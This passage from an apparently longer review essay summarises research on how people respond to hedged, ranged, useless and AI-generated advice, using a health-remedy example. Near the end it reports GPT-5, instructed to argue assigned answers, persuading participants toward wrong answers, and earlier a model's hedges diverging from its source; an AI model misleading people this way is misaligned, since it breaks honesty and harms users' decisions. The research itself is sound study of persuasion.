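| Wording | Rating compared with a definite prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am very confident that…" | Higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
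| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that…" | The same |
| The Cubs "are more likely to win" | No lower |
| A range, such as 197 to 217 total points | No lower |
| The Cubs "will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am not sure, but I think that…" | Lower |

People rated the unsure advisor lower, but with one exception they did not rate uncertain advice lower. They were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice when they made their own predictions. In a later study, about 83 percent of participants chose an advisor who gave approximate chances over one who made definite predictions, regardless of which they saw first.

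The exception was "probably". The lack of a number doesn't easily explain this, because people accepted "more likely to win", which has no number either. "Probably" may sound like the speaker's own doubt because it softens a prediction, while "more likely" compares two teams. If so, listeners react to what a word implies about the advisor as well as to the probability it conveys.

It may also matter whether advisors refer to themselves. Participants rated "there is a 57% chance" above a definite prediction, but rated "I am X% confident" no better than a definite prediction. The comparison is indirect and the difference is modest. It suggests that "I" can be harmless when followed by a reasonably high percentage, whereas "I am not sure" conveys doubt without indicating how much. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, in its discussion of subjective and objective uncertainty, suggests a possible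 reason why people dislike admitted ignorance. Not knowing an existing fact may be more embarrassing than being unsure about an event that is still undetermined, because the ignorance is the individual's own.

These results can be consistent with the preference for overconfident stock advisors because the experiments made different comparisons. Price and Stone compared an advisor who said 80 percent with one who said 65, and Sah and colleagues compared 95 percent with 30. In both cases people favored the advisor who gave the higher number, at least when they had no clear track record to go on. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared advice that included a percentage with advice that didn't, and found that adding one did no harm. Listeners can prefer high probabilities to low ones and still distrust someone who claims to know the result of a baseball game. The preference for uncertain advice in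 the 2018 studies was stronger when the stated probability was higher.

The sports studies are a limited guide to how people respond to speculative advice, because the advisors recommended favourites, which have at least an even chance of winning. A remedy with a 20 percent chance of working will probably fail. People might still respect an advisor who says so, but they may find the advice much less attractive than a 57 percent chance of a win.

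### How people turn probability words into numbers

When an advisor says "likely" or "possible" instead of giving a percentage, the listener has to work out what probability the advisor means. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, first measured how people do this, as a baseline. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The researchers combined 14 phrases, including "almost certain" and "unlikely", with 60 statements. Each participant judged every phrase twice, which gave 188 answers per phrase. Participants could not know whether a stranger's boss had two pets, so their own opinions were unlikely to affect how they read the phrase.

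The most common answer rose steadily as the phrases became more confident. Belem and colleagues took their phrases from studies that the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues published in 1986 and 2008, and the order agreed with that earlier work. As a group, people clearly share a rough scale, but individuals differ considerably in the number they attach to a given phrase, as the older studies also found.

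For some decisions, readers only need to agree on which words convey a higher chance. If an assistant describes one remedy as "likely" to help and another as "possible", most readers will know which to try first. Because "probably" conveys a higher chance than "possibly", a suggestion with "probably" should usually persuade people more, even if both sound less sure than a plain statement. But readers can't tell from this ranking alone whether either remedy is worth its price, because that depends on the probability each reader attaches to the word.

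The older studies found that people read the same phrase differently depending on how serious the event is and how common it usually is. For example, the same reader may infer different probabilities from "a blood clot is possible" and "a better night's sleep is possible." Belem and colleagues chose neutral statements to avoid this effect, so their results may understate the confusion over health advice.

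The baseline study also asked only what the speaker believed. A listener who correctly infers that an advisor means 70 percent can still think the advisor is wrong. Whether the listener adopts that probability depends on how much they trust the advisor, and a hedge such as "I'm not sure" can affect that trust as well as the probability they infer.

A hedge can also change before it reaches the reader. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each describing a finding as "probable". The headline on human causes of climate change described what scientists "conclude", while the one on early vaccination and autism mentioned only a "possible link". Many readers would welcome the weaker wording about vaccination because that finding is false, but it means a hedge in an assistant's summary may reflect the model's own assessment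 of a claim rather than the uncertainty expressed in the source. The researchers tested ten models and found that a statement's truth affected how the models interpreted probability phrases much more than it affected how people did.

Advisors generally prefer words to numbers, even though words are vague. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, note that words can save face and shape what the listener thinks and does. An institution might try to fix the vagueness by publishing a key in which, for example, "likely" means 60 to 80 percent. Dhami and Mandel conclude that such ranges don't remove the imprecision. Even a reader who remembers the key can't tell whether the advisor meant 61 percent or 79.

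According to the research that *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (Strueder and Windschitl) builds on, people who receive two forecasts more often end up with a judgment more extreme than either one when the forecasts are in words, such as "rather likely", than when they are percentages. People take the second "rather likely" as an extra reason to believe, whereas they still read two forecasts of 60 percent as 60 percent. Two forecasts can justify more confidence if they are independent, but the answers of two AI assistants may not be.

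### What a range around an estimate adds

A range can also show how far an estimate may be off. A dose of "about 300 milligrams, probably between 200 and 400" gives more information than "300 milligrams", but also expresses more uncertainty. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested whether expressing this uncertainty makes people less likely to follow the advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted sports scores, deaths from COVID-19 or the preferences of other survey respondents. After making their own prediction, everyone saw an advisor's best guess. Some also saw a range with a stated chance of containing the true answer, such as a 75 percent chance that two football teams would score 30 to 60 points in total.

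In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advisor's best guess more when it came with a range, although the difference was significant in only seven. The effect was small. In the sports studies, the share of choices that favoured the advisor's guess rose by about 3 percentage points. In the study of COVID-19 deaths, the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52. When the guesses were about survey respondents' preferences, people chose the human advisor's guess 35 percent of the time without a range and 41 percent with one. It made no difference whether the range had a 75 or a 95 percent chance of containing the answer.

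Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. An advisor who admits that the future is uncertain may seem more credible than one who gives a single number. People can also compare their own estimate with a range, and if it falls outside, they may decide that their estimate was wrong.

Ranges also made people more likely to take bad advice. In one baseball study, the advisor's predictions were random numbers, and participants' own predictions were more accurate. They still chose the advisor's number 31 percent of the time without a range and 35 percent of the time with one. In another study, people followed good advice about 8 percentage points more often than random advice, so they could partly tell the two apart, but adding a range didn't detectably help them do so. Showing people the advisor's past results didn't change the effect of the range. If a range looks equally reasonable around good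 and bad guesses, it can lead people to take more advice without helping them judge which advice is good.

### A single hedged suggestion with no feedback

The person with cramps has one suggestion and no record of how often the assistant is right about remedies. In the weight-guessing experiment, the group without feedback was in the most similar position. Its results predict that "I'm not sure, but magnesium might help" will lead to fewer purchases than "magnesium stops night cramps", but will still influence many people who read it. People who could buy feedback checked unsure advisors more often than confident ones, so the hedge may also lead more people to look for a second source. The courtroom experiments give no reason to expect this person to distrust a confident but wrong assistant, because a confident advisor loses credibility only when the listener discovers the error.

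A percentage should have a different effect from an admission of doubt. If the assistant says that magnesium has "about a 60 percent chance" of helping, the sports studies predict that people will follow the suggestion about as readily as a definite one, and may think better of the assistant. Honest advisors therefore lose little by giving realistic odds, but the odds are less useful as a warning, since a made-up percentage or range would probably earn the same respect.

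People who never learn the outcome still judge the advisor. In the experiments described in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, they did this by how often the advice agreed with opinions they already held with confidence. This worked well when the advisor's errors were independent of their own, but it distorted their trust in predictable ways when the two made the same mistakes. A user who already believes magnesium helps may therefore take the assistant's agreement as a sign that it is reliable, and pay less attention the next time it says "might".

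Findings differ on who is most impressed by confidence. Price and Stone found that students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, more strongly preferred the overconfident advisor. Pulford and colleagues found no link between that measure and persuasion in their first two experiments. Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is highly certain. Enjoying thought and reflecting before answering are different traits, which may explain some of the conflict. It would be unsafe to assume that thoughtful users always discount a confident assistant or are always swayed by one.

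Findings on precision conflict, and the conflict matters more for health advice. Gaertig and Simmons cite earlier research in which people were more likely to choose advisors who gave more precise estimates, but their own studies found that ranges made advice slightly more persuasive. Rude (2023), in a talk on expert forecasts, asks whether the results depend on what kind of uncertainty people think they are facing. People know that a basketball score is partly luck, so an expert who gives a range sounds realistic. Whether magnesium relieves night cramps may seem more like a fact that a competent advisor ought to know. If people see it that way, even "a 60 percent chance" could sound like ignorance and reduce the assistant's influence. The same percentage may sound like expertise if they think the remedy works only for some people.

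## Experiments on expertise, fluency and advice labelled as poor

People who can't check advice may judge it by who gave it, how well it reads, or what warning comes with it. An AI assistant's answer about cramps may read like a specialist's and still carry a notice that it could be wrong. Experiments, mostly with human advisors, have tested how much each of these matters, and in some of them researchers told people that the advice was worthless.

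### How far a poor reputation lowers the weight of advice

The largest body of evidence on an advisor's reputation is *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023), which statistically combines 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. All the datasets came from judge-advisor experiments that used the weight-of-advice formula. The researchers sorted the results by advisor quality, based on what the judges had learned about the advisor. For example, a novice counted as low quality, another participant as neutral, and an expert or the average of many earlier estimates as high quality.

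| Description of the advisor | Datasets | Average weight of advice | Weight after correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | 90 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| High quality | 45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Some datasets count in more than one row. The last column allows for studies that may have found low weights and remained unpublished.

When Bailey and colleagues tested several factors together, only the advisor's reputation predicted the overall weight of advice. The judge's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. Even when an advisor was described as poor, judges moved about a third of the way toward the advice, only 5 percentage points less than when the description was neutral. The researchers conclude that people hardly distinguish poor advisors from unknown ones, although one of their analyses found a significant difference between them.

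Resetting negative weights to zero pushes these averages up a little, but such cases are too rare to explain a weight of 0.32.

A weight of 0.32 may be reasonable. By the benchmark for combining two estimates, it is the best weight for an advisor whose error variance is about twice the judge's, and a novice's guess at the number of coins in a jar may well be that good. Bailey and colleagues could establish how accurate the advice was for only 35 percent of the results, so they couldn't say whether judges gave poor advisors too much weight. Their figures do show that people don't disregard advice just because the advisor is called a novice.

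The evidence is also limited by its age. The researchers searched the databases in February 2020 and followed up citations a year later, well before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In addition, most of the advisors only sent numbers through a computer, without explaining anything or answering questions.

People seem to give bad advice less weight when they have experienced it than when it is only described to them as bad. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) summarises earlier research in which advice shifted final estimates by almost 50 percent when judges considered it perfect, about 30 percent when it was average, and only about 10 percent when it was persistently bad.

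People can also be slow to learn that an advisor is poor. In three experiments that Yuan Chang Leong and Jamil Zaki summarize for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), participants predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from advisors who performed above, at or below chance. They met each advisor several times but still followed the advice more than the advisor's record justified. Judging by a computational model of their choices, they did so because they expected too much of the advisors at the start and then gave more weight to results that confirmed this expectation than to results that contradicted it.

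Giving participants accurate expectations at the start removed the excess optimism. Star ratings from earlier participants made it worse, because those participants had been too optimistic themselves. User ratings of an AI assistant could mislead new users in the same way if the raters never found out which of its suggestions were wrong.

Even with accurate information about an adviser, however, people may not make the best use of the advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. After each judgment, they saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers and could then revise their own answer. The advisers differed in accuracy, in average confidence, and in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. In the second experiment, the researchers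 described to participants both their own characteristics and each adviser's.

People adjusted to the different advisers and usually became more accurate, but they fell well short of making the best use of the information. They gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, and they had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser in general to a particular answer. They fell furthest short with the better advisers, so their main mistake was underusing good advice. Someone who knows that an AI assistant is often wrong about supplements faces a similar difficulty in deciding how much to doubt a particular suggestion about magnesium.

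Calling something advice may increase its influence. In *Advice taking vs. combining opinions*, Milyavsky and Gvili ran six experiments with 3,411 participants and found that people gave other people's estimates more weight when the researchers presented them as advice. Participants also trusted the source more and were more inclined to think it meant to help. An assistant that replies to a request for help is presenting its guess as advice, which is the more persuasive framing.

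### Advice that people know is useless

Some movement toward a poor advisor's estimate is reasonable, but the right weight for advice that carries no information is zero, so any systematic movement toward it needs another explanation. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which judges were told that the advice was useless but still adjusted their estimates toward it.

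This could happen because the judges didn't believe the description and used the advice on purpose. It could also be anchoring, which doesn't require any intention to use the advice. To separate the two, the researchers controlled for how much judges had intended to use the advice, and the adjustment remained. Anchoring was also equally strong whatever the quality of the advice. On this account, people deliberately give good advice extra weight, but a warning can remove only the deliberate part of the adjustment.

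In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (on the overuse of invalid advice), Schultze (2010) described the advice even more plainly, telling judges that it consisted of random numbers from a computer and had no validity. They still gave it some weight. Schultze traced this partly to a mistaken belief that the numbers had some validity, and the rest to the way people consider a number. They ask themselves whether it could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone who sees a random 900 kilometres for the distance between two cities may remember that the train takes a long time but not that the flight is short.

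*Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) compared the effects of the same numbers presented either as advice or as arbitrary values. In four experiments, people gave the arbitrary numbers less weight than advice, but the numbers still shifted their final judgments. How much participants changed their judgments was related to their confidence only when they thought they were receiving advice, which suggests that the arbitrary numbers influenced them even though they did not regard those numbers as informative. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer.

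The results support anchoring over the theory that people follow a suggestion only because they assume the speaker had a reason to make it. But genuine advice had more influence than arbitrary numbers, so the apparent reason for a suggestion probably matters too.

Anchoring is also less dependable than these experiments imply. If people adjust too little from an anchor, those in a hurry should end up closer to it. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier found no such effect of time pressure in four studies with 898 participants (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*). In the two studies that departed from the classical procedure, the anchoring effect disappeared. How much a useless number influences an estimate may therefore depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

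### From useless numbers to suggested actions

The experiments on useless advice apply most directly to an assistant's numerical suggestions, such as a dose, a price or how many days to wait before seeing a doctor. Suppose someone plans to take 200 milligrams of magnesium and then reads a figure of 400 that they know is a guess. If they give the guess the same 10 percent weight that participants gave persistently bad advice, they'll take 220, which is unlikely to matter. A guess of 4,000 milligrams with the same weight would bring them to 580.

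Numbers that people have reason to disregard can affect serious decisions, including those of professionals. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review, describes an experiment in which judges read about a serious injury and estimated the damages they would award. Half first ruled on a request to dismiss the case for supposedly falling short of a $75,000 minimum for federal court. They awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for the other judges.

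Whether to buy magnesium is a yes-or-no decision, so a person can't move a tenth of the way toward the advice. If anchoring happens because people adjust too little from a number, it gives no reason to expect a useless suggestion to make anyone buy a supplement. If it works by bringing supporting facts to mind, it could affect this decision too. A person who reads "magnesium", even in a list of remedies drawn at random, may remember a friend who says it works.

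Experiments on coin flips come closer to measuring action, since participants had to spend points to get the useless advice. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) let people in a laboratory bet on five flips of a fair coin. Participants usually supplied the coins, and a different volunteer flipped each time, so nobody had reason to suspect a trick. Each person had five sealed envelopes containing predictions, and could pay 10 of their 300 points to open one before its flip. Those who didn't pay could open it afterwards for free, so curiosity alone was a poor reason to pay.

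The envelopes held different predictions for different people, so some were bound to see several correct ones in a row by luck. The chance of four in a row is 1 in 16. According to the New Statesman, people whose first prediction was right were three times as likely to buy the second as those whose first was wrong. After four correct predictions, the chance of buying the fifth rose from 15 to 40 percent. These people harmed themselves slightly by acting on worthless advice, although everyone could see that coins decided the outcome.

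They didn't know how anyone had produced the predictions, however. *When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) repeated the experiment with 750 participants and told some of them that the predictions were random as well. This made people significantly less willing to pay after a streak of correct predictions. Explaining why a particular suggestion is worthless can therefore reduce uptake where a general awareness of uncertainty does not. The explanation had much less effect when participants obtained predictions by donating to charity instead of paying an expert. The researchers suggest that people may have felt a good deed would keep the lucky streak going.

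The coin experiments still differ from a single hedged suggestion about cramps, because the buyers had watched the predictions come true. Experiments on moral advice allow a comparison in which the advisor has no record of success. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each person first read advice for or against, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor.

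When the moral advisor gave reasons, 75 percent of participants approved of pushing the stranger if the advice was in favour, and 18 percent if it was against. Without reasons, the figures were 78 and 19 percent. Advice attributed to ChatGPT had about as much effect, although people who followed it rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than those who followed the moral advisor rated the advisor's. A bare recommendation can change what people think someone should do. The experiment had no group without advice, so we can't tell how many opinions each recommendation changed, and nobody had described the advice as useless. Moral dilemmas may also make people unusually keen to let someone else decide, which is how Krügel and colleagues explain their result.

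So far, the findings on useless numbers are good evidence about doses and prices, but weaker evidence about whether people try a remedy at all. Researchers could test this directly by telling one group that a computer had picked magnesium at random from a list of remedies, and telling another group nothing. If more people in the first group bought magnesium, the findings would apply to actions too.

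### Hard questions, confident judges and distant advice

People give advice more weight when a question is difficult. In *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice*, Gino and Moore (2007) compared easy and hard judgments in two experiments designed so that the best weight was the same for both. Participants gave advice too little weight on the easy tasks and too much on the hard ones. They seem to have noticed that their own estimates were worse on the hard tasks without allowing for the advisor's being worse too.

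This is a particular danger with speculative advice. A question with little good evidence is hard for both the person and the assistant. The person with cramps knows they can't work out the answer, and may conclude that the assistant must know better. It usually does know more than they do, but there may still be no good evidence for the remedy.

Krügel and colleagues, drawing on the review by Kämmer and colleagues, report that people seek advice more readily on difficult tasks, but that it is less clear whether they also use it more. They add that people are more reluctant to follow advice when estimating something than when choosing between options. If so, experiments on estimates may understate how readily people follow a suggestion such as "try magnesium".

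People also seem to give advice more weight when a question has no checkable answer. When advisors were described neutrally, Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.35 for objective estimates, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service. Whether a remedy "works for you" resembles the second group. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* points out that most of these studies tested only one kind of question. Other differences between the studies could therefore account for part of the gap.

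By contrast, *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people discount advice when they are confident in their first decision and have little trust in the advice, and that these two factors together predict how much they discount it. Someone who is sure their cramps come from dehydration will probably resist a bad suggestion about magnesium. But if the pain is really from a blood clot, the same confidence may lead them to resist good advice to see a doctor.

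A 2004 study by the psychologist Ilan Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first estimate. But Yaniv grouped the distances into only three categories, near, intermediate and far, which could hide a more complicated pattern. Schultze and colleagues varied the distance more finely in six experiments, including the one on European capitals. People gave less weight to advice that was far from their first estimate, but also to advice that was very near it, because they then usually kept that estimate.

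In the same experiments, people gave distant advice less weight, but the absolute size of their adjustment kept growing as the advice moved further away. If someone expects to pay $20 for a supplement, a suggestion of $30 with a weight of 0.4 brings them to $24, while a suggestion of $100 with a weight of 0.2 brings them to $36. The second suggestion has half the weight but moves their estimate four times as far. An extreme guess from an assistant could therefore do more harm than a moderate one, even though people treat it with more suspicion.

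### Ease of reading and smooth delivery

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether fluency, in this case how easy a statement is to read, makes it seem true. They kept the content the same and varied only the colour of the text, showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to make out against a white background. People judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the fainter ones.

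Later experiments found limits to this effect. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008), in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, found that an easy-to-read statement seemed truer only if it stood out from the statements before it. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, trained people on statements in which easy reading was associated with falsehood, and they began to treat it as a sign of falsehood. People seem to learn from experience what fluency means. An assistant whose answers are always polished gives its users no contrast, which should weaken the effect within a conversation. Its answers could still seem truer than a clumsily written post on a health forum.

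Making text harder to read does not reliably improve people's answers. One well-known experiment had suggested that people solve tricky mathematical problems better when the font is hard to read, because the difficulty makes them think. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that people took slightly longer to answer with the harder font but were not right more often.

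In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) studied fluent speech using two videos of the same instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. Students who watched the smooth version expected to remember more, but they did not learn significantly more.

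In a second experiment, students watched the video and then studied a written version of the explanation for as long as they liked. Those who had watched the smooth instructor rated the teaching more highly but didn't spend significantly less time studying.

Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) ran a more realistic test, using a 22-minute lecture, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors, confidence in learning, and actual learning*. Students again rated the fluent instructor more highly, but overall they were no more confident that they had learned the material than students who saw the less fluent one. Longer exposure may give people a better basis for their confidence than style.

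These experiments did not involve advice, so they are indirect evidence about whether people follow suggestions. They make it likely that smooth writing improves people's opinion of an assistant, and possible that it makes an individual claim seem truer. They don't establish that people will buy more magnesium after reading a well-written sentence about it than after reading a clumsy one with the same content.

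### Wording that sounds expert

Toma and D'Angelo (2015), in *Tell-Tale Words*, studied how people without medical training judge the expertise behind online medical advice. They attributed more expertise to longer messages with fewer uses of "I" and fewer words expressing anxiety. These features are weak evidence that the advice is right, and a language model can write a message with all of them recommending any remedy.

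The results suggest that a hedge may sound more or less expert depending on its phrasing. "I'm not sure, but I'd worry about your potassium" uses "I" twice and includes an anxious word, while "The evidence for magnesium is weak" does neither. The second may therefore convey doubt about the remedy without making the writer seem ignorant, much as people in the sports studies preferred "there is a 57% chance" to "I am not sure". But readers who still take the writer for an expert may also be more willing to try the remedy, so the wording that best preserves an assistant's reputation may not be the safest for its users.

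Specific details impress people too, especially those who know little about the subject. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) asked one group of people to answer general-knowledge questions and describe images from various fields. A second group read descriptions by two of these people and decided who knew more. When readers saw one description from each person, they chose correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

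The less knowledgeable readers judged writers' expertise by how many specific statements they made, true or not. The more knowledgeable readers marked writers down for false ones. People who can't easily check a sentence such as "take 300 milligrams of magnesium glycinate an hour before bed" may therefore be the most likely to think it sounds expert. A vaguer suggestion backed by the same evidence would probably earn less credit.

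Krügel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people follow advice more readily when it is presented as analytical ("market research says") than as intuitive ("my intuition says"). The difference depends on the task, and people are more open to intuition in matters of taste. So "studies suggest that magnesium might help" could persuade people more than "my guess is magnesium", even if the studies are few and poor.

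In the meta-analysis, explicitly describing an advisor as high rather than low quality raised the average weight of advice by 16 percentage points, or 12 after the correction for missing studies. An impression of expertise from a few specific details would probably have a smaller effect, at least for numerical estimates.

### Warnings about an advisor's interests

A warning can include the reason advice may be wrong. For example, rules often require advisors who gain from a particular choice to disclose that interest so that people can allow for the bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people do allow for it. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisors had a closer look and suggested a value. Some advisors earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others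 when it was high.

Advisors who profited from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when participants did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when participants did. Participants discounted the suggestions more after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their own estimates rose from about $17 to $18. The researchers argue that disclosure made advisors feel freer to exaggerate and gave them a reason to, because they expected participants to discount their advice.

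Only part of this seems likely to apply to an AI assistant. A language model doesn't start recommending larger doses because a company puts a notice under its answers. The participants' difficulty is more relevant. They knew the advice was biased, and in which direction, but not by how much. A person who reads that a remedy "may not work" has a similar problem, because they can't tell from the warning how far to lower their expectations.

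A warning can make people more likely to follow advice even though they trust it less. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports this effect in six experiments. In a typical one, participants chose between two lotteries decided by the roll of a die, and an advisor recommended the worse lottery. When the advisor disclosed that they would gain from that choice, participants trusted the advice less but followed it more often.

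The researchers attribute this to social pressure. Once an advisor has disclosed a conflict of interest, refusing the advice can look like an accusation of dishonesty. Participants may also feel that the advisor is asking them for a favour.

The pressure to comply was weaker when someone other than the advisor disclosed the conflict, when the advisor didn't know that the participant had learned of it, when participants could change their minds later, and when they could decide in private. Without that pressure, the loss of trust is more likely to lower compliance, as a warning is supposed to do. Disclosure can also improve the advice itself if advisors can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisors who could avoid a conflict often did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it.

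Someone who asks an AI assistant about cramps can usually decide in private, wait a day and ignore the answer without offending anyone. The social pressure in the lottery experiments is therefore a weak reason to expect a warning from the assistant to increase compliance. That pressure may matter more if a doctor or pharmacist passes on the assistant's suggestion in person and says it is only a guess, because the patient then has to turn down a human being.

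## Experiments on how much weight people give to AI advice

Most of the advice in the experiments so far came from people or consisted of numbers that the researchers attributed to people. People might weigh advice from an AI system differently for two reasons. Their beliefs about AI may lead them to give more or less weight to anything labeled as AI advice. An AI system may also write differently from a person, and its writing may persuade people regardless of what they believe about its source.

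Judging by two experiments described earlier, telling people that advice comes from a machine rather than a person makes little difference by itself. Hütter and Fiedler found that people responded the same way to numerical advice from a person and from a computer, and Krügel and colleagues found that moral advice changed opinions about as much when they attributed it to ChatGPT. Experiments with conversational AI usually change both the stated source and the text of the advice, so people who seem to prefer AI advice may partly be responding to better arguments.

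### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

Two well-known results from before ChatGPT seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including some errors, were less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the person. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor design and found that participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

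Differences in design explain much of the conflict between these results. In the 2015 experiments, participants saw the algorithm fail and then made an all-or-nothing choice between it and an alternative, often their own judgment. The 2019 experiments measured how far people moved toward advice from an algorithm whose past performance they hadn't seen, compared with advice from strangers. Someone can prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still prefer their own opinion to both. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate.

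In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that people favour AI when they consider it more capable than a person and don't think the task calls for attention to the individual. Otherwise, they tend to favour a person. People often think medical advice does call for individual attention, so the person with cramps might well choose a pharmacist over a chatbot. But this preference doesn't show how much weight people give a chatbot's advice once they have decided to ask it.

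### Weights on personal and company AI

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) estimated these weights in a judge-advisor experiment with 69 participants, who played an online game as part of a university course. Acting as city managers, they forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The screen attributed each recommendation to the city's own AI system, an outside personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had chosen all the numbers in advance, so no real AI system or expert took part.

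Each participant saw each source alone in two rounds. The table shows two ways of summarising how far they moved.

| Supposed source | Pooled weight | 95% interval for pooled weight | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

Company AI ranks first by one measure and last by the other. The pooled weight is the single number that best fits all the revisions, and it gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose someone moves 80 units toward advice that is 100 units away and ignores advice that is 10 units away. The individual weights are 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4, but the pooled weight is (100 × 80 + 10 × 0) / (100² + 10²), or 0.79.

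The intervals overlap so much that the experiment gives no good evidence of a preference for any source. All participants also saw the sources in the same order and with different forecasting tasks, so practice or the tasks could have produced a difference. The individual averages all lie between the averages for neutral and high-quality advisors in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis.

In two further rounds, participants saw recommendations from both AI systems. They gave a weight of 0.37 to the company's system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first forecast.

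In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's recommendation. They got it about half the time with a four-character code and about a quarter of the time with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never got it in ten rounds. When an experiment shows advice automatically, the average weight it measures therefore doesn't account for people who wouldn't have looked at the advice.

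### AI and human advisors in conversation

A chatbot can also argue for its advice and answer objections. Jones and colleagues compared 140 people who discussed reasoning questions with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with 123 who discussed them with another participant. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told every advisor, human or AI, which one to argue for. They told the participants only that they would talk to "an advisor". Each conversation lasted up to five minutes, and participants then saw the correct answer.

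Participants ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisors. Those figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. When participant and advisor disagreed in their first conversation, before the advisor had any track record, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 50 percent of the time.

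Participants' beliefs about their advisor don't seem to explain this gap. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as one, but 53 percent of those who talked to a person also thought their advisor was an AI. These mistaken participants adopted the advisor's answer about as often as those who correctly guessed that it was a person.

Another of the experiments, with 420 students, supports the same conclusion. Some students talked with an AI, while others saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer as correct. On the last question, which the students had originally answered correctly with about 95 percent confidence, the AI always recommended the wrong answer. Of the students who saw only the message, 17 percent switched to that answer, compared with 42 percent of those who talked with the AI. Much of the AI's influence therefore came from what it wrote in the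 conversation.

The AI's advantage over people may be smaller outside the experiment. The human advisors were strangers with no special knowledge, and even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. A pharmacist would presumably argue better about cramps than these strangers did about physics. The AI also had instructions to persuade people, while an ordinary assistant is supposed to help them.

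In the final conversation, where the advisor always disagreed with the participant, the AI persuaded people 78 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. Human advisors persuaded them 65 and 33 percent of the time. Selective reliance, the gap between the two rates, was 15 points with the AI and 32 with a person, although this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a fluent AI advisor's persuasive advantage over a human may be greater when its answer is wrong.

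### Following wrong answers from an assistant

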